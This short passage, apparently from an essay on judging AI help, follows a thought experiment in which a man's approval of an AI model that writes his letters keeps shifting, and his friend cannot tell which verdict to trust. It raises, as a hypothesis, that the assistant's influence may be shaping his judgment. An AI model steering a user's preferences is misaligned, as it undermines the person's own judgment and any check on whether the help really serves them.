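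He might also approve at first, disapprove when he sees the old requests, and approve again after two weeks of finished letters. The shock of the comparison may have worn off by then, or the assistant's influence may have returned. The friend could repeat the final question after another month without the assistant, but if he disapproved then, she still couldn't be sure which answer to believe.
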